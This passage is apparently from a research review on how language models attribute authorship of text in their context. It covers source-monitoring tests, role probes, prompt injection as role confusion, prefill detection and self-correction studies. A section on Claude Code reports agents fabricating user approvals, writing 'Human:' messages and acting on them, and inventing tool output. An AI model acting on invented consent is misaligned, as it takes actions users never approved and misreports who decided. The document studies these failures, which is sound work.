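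Another possible explanation, suggested by the order of the questions, is that a model simply repeated the answer it had just read. During the test, the feedback gave the correct answer to the previous question, and the next question followed in the same message. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback* prints a ten-pair list for this condition. The correct answers are own, supplied, own, supplied, supplied, own, own, supplied, own, supplied, so the answer changes at seven of the nine steps. A model that repeated the previous answer would get seven of the last nine questions wrong, and its d′ would be about −0.9 or −1.3, depending on its first answer.

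That is close to Gemma 12B's −0.95. If the study used this list, the model may have been copying the most recent answer rather than systematically mistaking its own words for supplied ones and the reverse. Nobody seems to have tested this. An order in which the answer repeated as often as it changed would distinguish the two explanations, because copying would then give a d′ near zero.

Feedback also made copying worse. The odds of a reading hallucination were 3.7 times as high with feedback as without it, and the effect was stronger at the larger set size. Llama 3.3 almost never made the error. Messages with feedback were longer and mixed comments on an old pair with the words of a new one, which may have confused the smaller models.

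### When confidence misleads

Llama 3.3 produced the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence. At set size 20 with feedback, it had the best discrimination in the study, but its Type 2 AUC was only 0.34. Someone who trusted its more confident answers over its less confident ones would have done worse than someone who ignored the ratings.

The scoring limits what this result shows about the model. A run in which every answer was right has no Type 2 AUC, and Llama 3.3 had many such runs, so the 0.34 describes only the runs with at least one mistake. Each run also had just ten questions, so a single confident error could lower the figure a lot.

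The calculation also combines the model's own words with supplied ones. Suppose a model always gives a confidence rating of 6 for one kind of word and 5 for the other, and makes all its mistakes on the kind rated 6. Its Type 2 AUC will be below 0.5 even though its confidence never varies within either kind. Ranjan and colleagues avoided this problem in the first experiment by using only supplied words, but in the second they used all the words. When they analysed supplied words separately using gamma, Llama 3.3's confidence became a better guide to its accuracy under feedback. They note that the low overall figure reflects differences in confidence between the two kinds of word.

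So the ratings were misleading to a user who saw all the answers together, but the result does not show that the model was more confident about the supplied words it misjudged than about those it judged correctly. A test should report the measure for each kind of word as well as for both combined.

Gamma also has a weakness here, because more than half of its 9,600 possible values could not be computed and the rest came from only five or ten answers each. Each run could yield one value for the model's own words and one for supplied words. A value could not be computed when the model got every answer right, got every answer wrong or always gave the same rating.

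A comparison within runs is easier to trust. In the 4,519 runs that contained both right and wrong answers, confidence in the two differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points higher for wrong answers with it, and differences this small are of no practical use.

### Whether the early pairs were still in the transcript

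All of this assumes that the model received the full conversation. The study ran its models in Ollama, a program for running open models locally, and left the context length at its default. If a conversation exceeds that length, Ollama can drop the early pairs, leaving the model without the text it needs to answer questions about them.

Ollama's default context length has changed several times. Version 0.6.7 raised it from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, according to a code note by tidely in *ollama*. It now depends on the graphics processor's memory, ranging from about 4,000 tokens on small processors to 256,000 on the largest, according to Ollama's *Context length*. That change came with version 0.15.5, whose release notes appear in Renovate Bot's *chore(deps): update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.15.5* (2026), dated 6 February. A saved Gemma 12B run that psychscanner cites has 1 November 2025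 in its file name, so it probably had a limit of 4,096 tokens, unless someone had changed the setting on the university's machines. The dates of the other runs are less clear.

When a conversation exceeds the context limit, the code in Ollama version 0.5.13 keeps the system instructions and the latest message, then adds earlier messages, newest first, for as long as they fit. It drops the rest without notifying the model.

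Judging from Ranjan and colleagues' published prompts, a turn took very roughly 50 tokens without feedback and 150 with it. The conversations without feedback, including their instructions, should therefore have fitted within the limit at both set sizes. With feedback, twenty turns would only just have fitted, and forty would have come to about 6,000 tokens, well over the limit.

Losing the whole opening of a conversation would not always matter. In the psychscanner demonstration, the questions follow the original order of the pairs, so at set size 40 the pair in question would always be 20 turns back. That is near the edge of a 4,096-token limit, so small differences in wording could determine whether the pair was still in the context.

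The main result still holds after this check, because most models had a d′ near zero at set size 20 without feedback, where no text should have been missing. The comparison between set sizes under feedback is less secure. Llama 4 improved over the course of the questions at set size 20 but declined sharply at set size 40, and Llama 3.3's improvement became weak and noisy at the larger size. Ranjan and colleagues attribute such changes to memory load, but missing text could also cause them. A record of how many tokens the model received at each turn would show which explanation is right.

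### How independent the runs were

With 72,000 questions, even small differences are statistically significant. The significance calculation treats each run as a separate participant, like a new person in a human experiment. Unlike different people, though, a model given the same text twice should produce nearly the same answers at a temperature of zero, the setting used here, because it always picks its most likely next token.

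Ranjan and colleagues say that the pairs appeared in random order, but the tutorials load them from a fixed file, and the first four pairs in the saved Gemma run are the same as in the demonstrations. The order may have been randomised only once, when someone made the file. In that case, many of the 200 runs in a condition would be near-copies, differing mainly in which answer option came first and in small numerical variations. The percentages would still describe how a model did on that list, but the error bars would be too narrow to apply to other lists.

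### Active parameters and newer models

According to the abstract, the results depend more on a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, than on its total parameters. The evidence is Llama 4, which is the largest model in the study at about 109 billion total parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. In the delayed test, after adjusting for the other factors, its odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times those of Gemma 12B. Compared with the same Gemma 12B baseline, the odds were 1.6 times as high for Gemma 27B and 4.5 times as high for Llama 3.3, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token.

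That order fits the idea, but Llama 4 is the only mixture-of-experts model in the group. Its training data and design also differ from those of the Gemma models, and either difference could explain its result. A proper test would compare several mixture-of-experts models with similar training but different numbers of active parameters. Ranjan and colleagues also say the idea still needs testing on more models.

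One later run points the other way, but it is weak evidence. In May 2026, psychscanner published a demonstration with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token. The model answered all ten questions correctly in the delayed test with feedback, each time with the highest confidence. Coin flips would produce a perfect score about once in a thousand attempts. But this was a single run, the feedback included source labels, and gpt-oss-120b can reason before it answers.

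No full replication on current models appears to have been published. All six models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a leading agent would perform today. A newer model might do the task easily while the transcript is intact, but it could still fail after compaction or in a new session.

Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to testing current agents, but they measure different things. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models could identify which outside information had influenced their answers, including suggestions from users. None of the eleven frontier models was accurate for every type of information. A model could pass the word-pair test and fail this one, because it could correctly attribute a suggestion to the user without being able to report whether the suggestion changed its answer.

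*XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user. The agents often presented the advice as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think" or "my proposed fix", which looks like the opposite of the usual confusion. In both models analysed, the rate of this first-person wording more than doubled when the advice was misleading. However, another language model classified the wording, and an agent might write "I think" either because it has lost track of who made the suggestion or because it has considered the suggestion and agrees.

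### People and word pairs

The comparison with people is also loose. The models saw word pairs from a human study by the same laboratory, but Ranjan and colleagues compare only the general patterns because the human experiments had different designs and numbers of trials. The clearest similarity is that most of the models, like people after a delay, leaned towards attributing words to outside sources. But several models could barely tell the sources apart, while people usually do well above chance.

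The relatedness of the two words seems to affect people and models differently. People think of a related word so easily that they may later believe they saw it. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on source accuracy, though in the first experiment they copied related words slightly more reliably. A supplied word that is also the most likely continuation is easy for a model to reproduce.

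Human versions of the task often allow a third answer, "new", for words that did not appear earlier. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 people familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", then mixed new words into the test. The models' test had neither new words nor a "new" option. If a model could find no trace of a pair, it still had to answer "own" or "supplied", and its bias toward one of them would determine the answer. Adding new words would show how often a model attributes a source to a word that had not appeared.

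The test materials are a more basic limit, because it doesn't matter whether "rough" or "smooth" goes with "sandpaper", and neither word can be false. An agent's guesses matter to its task and often resemble what a document might contain. For example, its guess that the library's gas use rose 10 percent could plausibly appear in an energy report. That resemblance could make the guess harder for the agent to recognise as its own than a word in a list. It could also be easier to recognise, if the agent's reasoning about it is still in the transcript. Ranjan and colleagues list documents, tool outputs and factual statements among the things their method does not yet cover.

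## How a model identifies who wrote a passage

In the word-pair study, most of the models could barely tell their own words from supplied ones after a delay, although the transcript normally still showed which were which. Knowing what evidence a model could use to judge who wrote a passage can help explain such failures.

The role tag is the most direct cue. Position also helps, because text that follows a question is usually the answer to it. Style and content are cues too. A short request suggests a user, and a table of gas readings suggests a tool. The last cue is how well the text matches the model's predictions. The model predicts what comes next at every point in a text, and its own words tend to match those predictions better than words from other sources do.

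In most transcripts these cues agree. When the agent in the library task guesses a 10 percent rise, the guess has the model's tag, comes straight after the price lookup and sounds like the model's reasoning. The cues conflict when the agent rereads its saved note a month later, because the text now has a tool's tag and follows a tool call but is still in the model's wording. The model's judgment about who wrote the note then depends on which cue has the most weight.

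### Reading the role a model assigns

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, March 2026) introduced role probes to study how a model identifies who wrote a passage. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A role probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate which role the model has assigned to the token.

To train the probes, the researchers wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. Since the words were identical under every tag, the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations. For any token in a new text, a probe then gives a probability for each role.

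The researchers tried this on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning, and gave the user's text 3 percent. The average for the reasoning was 83 percent when they removed all the tags, and 85 percent when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. User-style text similarly kept its apparent role in all four open models they tested.

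So style can outweigh tags, at least in the activations. A probe alone can't show what a model would answer if asked who wrote the text. In October, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models this directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They found that models use different mixtures of content and structure, and seldom rely on the one method that always works, which is to find the marker that opens the message and read the role next to it.

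They trace the problem to training. In ordinary conversations, all the cues point to the same writer, so a model can learn to rely on style and still be right nearly every time. Its mistakes appear only when the cues conflict, as they do when an agent rereads its own notes. If the library agent words its guess like a line from an energy report, it may mistake the guess for one.

### Position and shared memory

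The effect of position is easiest to see in experimental systems where models share internal memory instead of text. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache records each token's position in the text but has no field for who wrote it.

In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) let one copy of a model read the cache of another copy, its partner. Each copy had a private card for choosing a delivery service. One card might list speed as the priority and the other reliability, and only the partner's card gave the surcharge for Thursday deliveries. The first copy read its own card and the partner's cache, then answered multiple-choice questions, including which priority it had been assigned at the start. Xu ran 600 rounds with each of two small open models, changing the names and priorities each time. In separate rounds,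 for comparison, the partner sent a short text message about its decision instead of its cache.

| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen3-4B claimed the partner's priority | Llama-3.1-8B claimed the partner's priority |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 0% | 0% |
| Cache, at the same positions as the receiver's own text | 49% | 49% |
| Cache, moved in front of the receiver's own text | 5% | 43% |
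| Text message signed with the partner's name | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 15% | 0% |

When the two memories overlapped, both models claimed the partner's priority as their own about half the time, even though the partner's card included its holder's name. A receiver that ignored ownership would do the same, because each priority belonged to each copy equally often. Both models also gave the right surcharge in every answer, so the information itself had arrived intact.

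Moving the cache helped Qwen a great deal and Llama very little. Even in Qwen, it didn't improve attribution in the full sense. When Xu asked which priority the partner had, the receiver answered correctly less often after the move than before, because the partner's priority now had less influence on all the receiver's answers.

Most agents exchange text, so these error rates don't apply to them. The signed message result is more relevant, and in that test both models kept the message's contents apart from their own assignment. But Xu's messages were shorter than the cards, which may have made them easier to keep separate.

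### Whether the model would have written it

It is easy to mistake the trace of a model's own computation for a memory of writing. Suppose a transcript contains the sentence "gas use will probably rise by about 10 percent". When the model processes this transcript, its activations just before "10" favour some continuations over others. The word "10" fits if it was among the likely continuations, and is surprising if the model favoured "25" and gave "10" a low probability.

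The model can compute all this from the transcript alone, whoever wrote the sentence. The cue therefore indicates whether the model would have written a passage at that point, which is slightly different from whether it did. A second copy of the model working as a helper could produce text that fits almost as well. Text the model did write can also come to fit less well, for example if the harness has since deleted the reasoning that led up to it.

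Models process their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. They had five open models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. They report that, overall, entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text.

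The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. In OLMo-3, a model family with public checkpoints, the effect appeared after the first stage of assistant training, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After the next stage, it also appeared for text in a user message or with no tags. A model might therefore still process its own note as familiar when the note comes back from a memory store.

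Low entropy doesn't prove that the model wrote a passage, though. Entropy is also low on text the model memorised in training, and even in base models it falls after a run of predictable words. A well-known quotation in a document could look much like the model's own output by this measure.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant to write something. The experiment used a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's turn. In the main example, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When Lindsey asked about the word in the next turn, the model called it an accident.

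A concept such as bread has a characteristic pattern of activations, which researchers can extract and add to a model while it runs. Lindsey then added the pattern for "bread" to the activations just before the prefilled word, without changing the text. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

Since the transcript was the same in both cases, the difference in the answers must have come from the activations. This is good evidence that the model checks a word against what it was previously inclined to write. But the check can fail, since the model's second answer was wrong: the word was still a prefill. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the newest at the time. Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable", and the experiment did not include any long tasks.

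G. and Lindsey found that models can report a prefill when asked, but that the report depends on a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy. The model uses this reporting mechanism only just before it has to answer. An agent could therefore process its own text differently throughout a task without ever identifying who wrote what.

### Detecting prefilled text

The largest test of prefill detection is in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026). They began with 1,527 harmless choices, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven different wordings and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. Then they inserted text that argued for one side, in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier turn. They then asked the model whether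 any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on prefilled text and its accuracy on its own text. Guessing gives 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55 and 68 percent, depending on where the prefill was, and some of the other seven models did no better than chance.

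Opus 4.5 scored 68 percent, with a strong bias towards claiming text as its own. It recognised only 9 to 35 percent of the prefills that went against its preferences, but it never disowned text it had written. Averaging 35 percent on the first kind with 100 percent on the second gives 67.5 percent. The model answered "me" unless the evidence was strong, and its "not me" answers were right. With the most helpful of the prompts that Wang and colleagues tried, it caught 95 percent of the prefills in its reasoning.

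They also recorded whether the model followed the inserted text or went back to its usual preference. The two measures were almost unrelated. For Opus 4.5, they came apart in about a third of the trials or more:

| Where the prefill was | Called it foreign but followed it | Called it its own but went back to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
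| In an earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

In further experiments, an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models called the text foreign, and an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it. A model that abandons the text may therefore disagree with it without having noticed that someone else wrote it.

Results on transcripts of longer work depended heavily on the setting. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own runs from other models' well on software tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones, so their answers may have partly reflected a tendency to take credit for good work as well as a judgment about authorship.

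Part of the apparent skill came from the test software. The Inspect framework added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially once Wang and colleagues removed them. A tester who never looked at the raw requests would have attributed all of the skill to recognising authorship.

### Altering an answer as the model writes it

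In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asks a model a simple factual question. Each time the model writes "the", software replaces it with another word before the model continues. In one example, "the" becomes "scarf" throughout. Cetoli doesn't ask the model about tampering. He combined 100 questions with 101 replacements and gave the resulting 10,100 trials to each of 19 open models. Three of the 19 also served as judges and classified every reply by majority vote.

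The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1 percent for Phi-4 to 46 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. A model answering normally would have almost no reason to make such a remark, so a 50 percent chance level does not apply here. Between 62 and 97 percent of replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and 12 to 48 percent still contained the right answer. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 stated that a word had been switched.

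Models that did comment usually made up an explanation. Gemma 3 27B replied that it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B, whose answer about the English alphabet now contained "doormat", attributed the word to a typing mistake by the user. This is a clear source error because the word was in the model's own turn.

The low rate of correct explanations counts against the models less than it seems to, because nobody had told them that tampering was possible, and a slip is a sensible first guess when an odd word appears in your own text. The word "the" would also have disappeared from any explanation of the switch that a model tried to give.

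Cetoli also measured how surprising the next eight tokens were to each model after a swap. They were more surprising than in a normal answer for all 19 models, but the size of the increase didn't predict which models would comment on the odd word. The model with the largest increase, gpt-oss-20b, commented in 13 percent of replies, and the model with the second largest did so in only 3 percent. A misplaced word would probably disrupt a model's predictions whoever wrote the text, so the increase shows that the models detected something odd, but not that they recognised interference with their own words. Putting the same odd words into a user's message would help to distinguish these two explanations.

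The benchmark leaves out the largest models, and Cetoli compressed several of the others to fit on one graphics card, so leading agents may well do better.

### Why yes-or-no questions mislead

Cetoli decided against asking models the seemingly simpler question "Did someone alter your answer?" because Hahami and colleagues had found that models tend to say yes. A model with that tendency would score well on a test made up only of altered answers, just as the word-pair models that mostly answered "supplied" scored well on supplied words.

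Models also lean toward one answer in practice. When asked whether software runs were its own, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successful runs. Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of prefilled transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly. But Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison, so a model that disowned all bad behaviour would have done just as well. When Xu asked models whether another participant's memory had been inserted into theirs, they said yes about as often after receiving a copy of their own memory as after receiving the other participant's.

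Including untouched passages reveals this kind of bias, but the question still alerts the model to possible tampering and may prompt a check that it would never make while working. A good score therefore shows that the model can answer correctly when asked, but not that it keeps track, without being asked, of who wrote each passage. Watching for spontaneous remarks can instead miss changes that the model noticed but didn't mention.

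### An agent that credited its instruction to the user

These experiments put text that the model didn't write into its turn. In January, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) described cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the text itself and then attributed it to him. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, he recounts asking the agent to preview an article and list the five worst errors. It found five typos, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked why, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

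In his other example, the agent was looking for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for some missing routes, then answered on his behalf that this was enough and that he would check the rest himself. Both errors were easy to undo. The reverse error occurred in *XYEval*, where agents presented a user's bad advice as their own idea.

In a second article, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) suspected that the harness was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model was so confident. If so, the model correctly read a mislabelled transcript.

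Claude Code gives the user role to a lot of text that no user typed. In one developer's logs, 86.7 percent of the entries with that role were things like tool results and template text, according to sg4tech's *claude user role is not human* (2026). In a June 2026 release note, Anthropic also listed a fix for messages from scheduled tasks and other software, which Claude Code had been treating as keyboard input. This shows that the harness can mistake other messages for the user's, but these messages came from outside the model, whereas Dwyer's were the model's own words.

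Other reports suggest that the error comes from the model. On the forum LessWrong, Edward James Young described how Claude Code, while monitoring training runs unattended, wrote itself messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. He saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A harness that mislabelled the model's text would not explain why the model wrote "Human:".

Someone replying to Young posted a similar case from March. The agent asked whether to commit some changes, received a notice that a background agent had finished, and then wrote "Yes, please commit" itself. The terminal, at least, attributed those words correctly, marking them with the symbol it uses for the agent's output and the user's real words with a different one. Dwyer later updated his second article to note that people had reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation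 had nearly filled the context window.

Confusion in the model seems to explain these later cases better, and the findings on style suggest how it could happen. "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, so a model that relies on style could attribute the phrase to the user even when it is tagged as the model's own. The harness may still contribute. If the agent has just asked a question and a software notice arrives where the user's answer would normally be, the model may supply the missing answer. yurukusa (2026), who collects bug reports about Claude Code, describes something similar with Opus 4.8. After the harness cancelled a group of tool calls and returned empty results, the model sometimes made up the output, and in one report it also made up a user instruction.

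The question is still open for Dwyer's own two cases. The raw requests to the model would settle it, because they would show whether "Please deploy" was labeled with the assistant's role or the user's when the model read it.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained these cases publicly. Its April 2026 review of Claude Code's problems traced complaints about forgetfulness to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and didn't identify a mix-up of speakers. The closest thing to an acknowledgement is a line in a July release note saying that notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred. Anthropic describes this change as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". That wording is a better fit for the model inventing the user's consent than for the harness mislabeling a message.

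Other changes in the same period rely less on the model's judgment. According to *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a message from another session or a parent agent no longer counts as the user's approval, whatever it contains. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that its programming interface also lets developers add instructions under the system role partway through a conversation, so they no longer have to put them under the user role. Measures like these let the harness refuse an action the user never approved, but they don't stop the model from telling someone like Dwyer that he approved it.

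## How an agent's earlier answers affect its later ones

In the library task, the model's guess that gas use will rise by 10 percent becomes part of its input at every later step. The guess can influence those steps whether or not the model can identify who made it. Researchers study this influence by changing the content or apparent author of a model's earlier turns and measuring what the model does next.

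In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the earlier text. A model's "own" answer here usually means text in the model's turn, whether or not the model generated it. Models can sometimes recognise their own text, so results from planted text may not carry over exactly to mistakes a model made itself.

### Errors that make later errors more likely

A long task can fail just because it has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. At 99 percent per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* whether p also falls during a run because the model reads its own earlier mistakes.

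Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

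Per-turn scoring compared each new total with the previous one, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit. Even though old mistakes didn't count again at later turns, per-turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

The drop in accuracy over many turns could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were right, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. Larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. When more of the past answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models.

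Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Earlier wrong answers did not make Qwen3 models that reason before answering less accurate. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because their training rewards correct answers as well as likely text. They also started each turn without their earlier reasoning in context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

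Two other remedies had mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the transcript helped Gemma 3 12B considerably, because it then had fewer mistakes to read. But a running total depends only on the last answer and the new number, while an agent working on a budget may need something from the first document it opened. Telling models to recheck their previous total at each turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then fell more steeply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

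The experiment varied how many earlier answers were wrong, but always presented them as the model's own. The same wrong totals in a user's message might do just as much harm. Self-conditioning is therefore evidence that models rely on bad text in their history, but not that they are confused about who wrote it.

It is also hard to say how often this happens in practice. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for mentions of repeated mistakes. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent in ALFWorld (simulated household chores). But an agent can also repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

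Later studies disagree about the size of the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that the performance of strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding when the conversation contained mistakes, but some of those mistakes were the users' rather than the assistant's. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) isolated the effect of the assistant's turns by neutralising them in 2,973 paired runs, and found a small average effect of +0.027.

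In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and replaced each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary. The next reply was often as good as with the full history, or better. In one example, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later told the model to use t-SNE instead. The model wrote correct code without the old reply, but when it could see that reply, it carried over a setting that suited only UMAP and introduced a bug. In the main experiment, however, the old replies came from the original chat logs, so a different model had written most of them.

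A mistake in the history can also be useful if the history shows how the agent fixed it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may always be easy to recover from.

### Sticking to a first answer

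*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether it matters whose answer the model sees. Models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received a second message that let them change their answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The second message also included invented advice, presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

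Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each condition. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates rose to 85.0 percent with the answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it visible. The model never changed its answer when it received no advice and could see its first answer.

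Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That increase is unjustified because the same model had produced the answer from the same question, so seeing it added no evidence. Psychologists call the equivalent tendency in people choice-supportive bias.

The model may have just copied what it saw. To check, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time but changed its own answers only 8.8 percent of the time, so it was still reading the question. Copying could still play a larger part when the question is hard and a wrong answer isn't obvious.

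In another version, the prompt said that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. So the bias depended on whose answer the model took it to be. But the prompt stated the source, so the experiment doesn't test how well a model can identify the source itself.

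The model also reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose it is 80 percent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

which is a drop of 17 percentage points, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. In this example that would be a drop of about 43 points, enough to make the model switch. Agreement moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

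GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. All of these models are now old. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) found signs that the bias is weaker in larger models. It also found a stronger bias when agents believed they were in control, which could matter for agents that choose their own next steps.

### Missing errors in the model's own turn

A model might stick to its answer because it can't find the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ruled this out by putting the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, or the user only asks the question and the model's reply is prefilled with "The answer is 3." Besides trivial questions like this one, the benchmark includes longer mathematical solutions with errors.

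Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the share of its accuracy on users' errors that it loses when the errors are in its own turn. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, and in 28 of 100 when the error is in its own turn, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average over 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5 percent, which is not the share of their own errors that they missed.

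The figure also doesn't estimate how often models overlook mistakes they really make, because it comes from planted errors that the models could often correct. Tsui separately collected real mistakes by the models and presented them as someone else's. The models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. In common sets of example conversations used to train assistants, the assistant almost never corrects itself. Half the examples in each set contain no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets produced by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets, the model's blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Reasoning models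 had little or no blind spot even without this extra training.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training, so the models already had the ability to correct these mistakes. "But" and "However" helped less. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the effect, but its formula implies that any added word that affects the model would work, which doesn't fit the difference between "Wait" and the other two words.

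Tsui also found a consistent difference in the models' activations between errors in the user's turn and errors in the model's own turn. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error made two small models correct more of the errors in their own turn, although the text hadn't changed. This is good evidence that the role a model assigns to a passage affects whether it corrects the passage. But the user's errors always came before the model's reply, and the model's own errors came partway through it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position.

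Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the tasks in which the model did not correct it. In some conditions, they then repeated the claim, character for character, in a user message, a calculator result or a block labelled as memory. In all conditions, they asked the model to audit its reasoning. The table gives the share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the claim.

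| Model and task | Only in its reasoning | Repeated in a user message | Repeated in a tool result | Repeated in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

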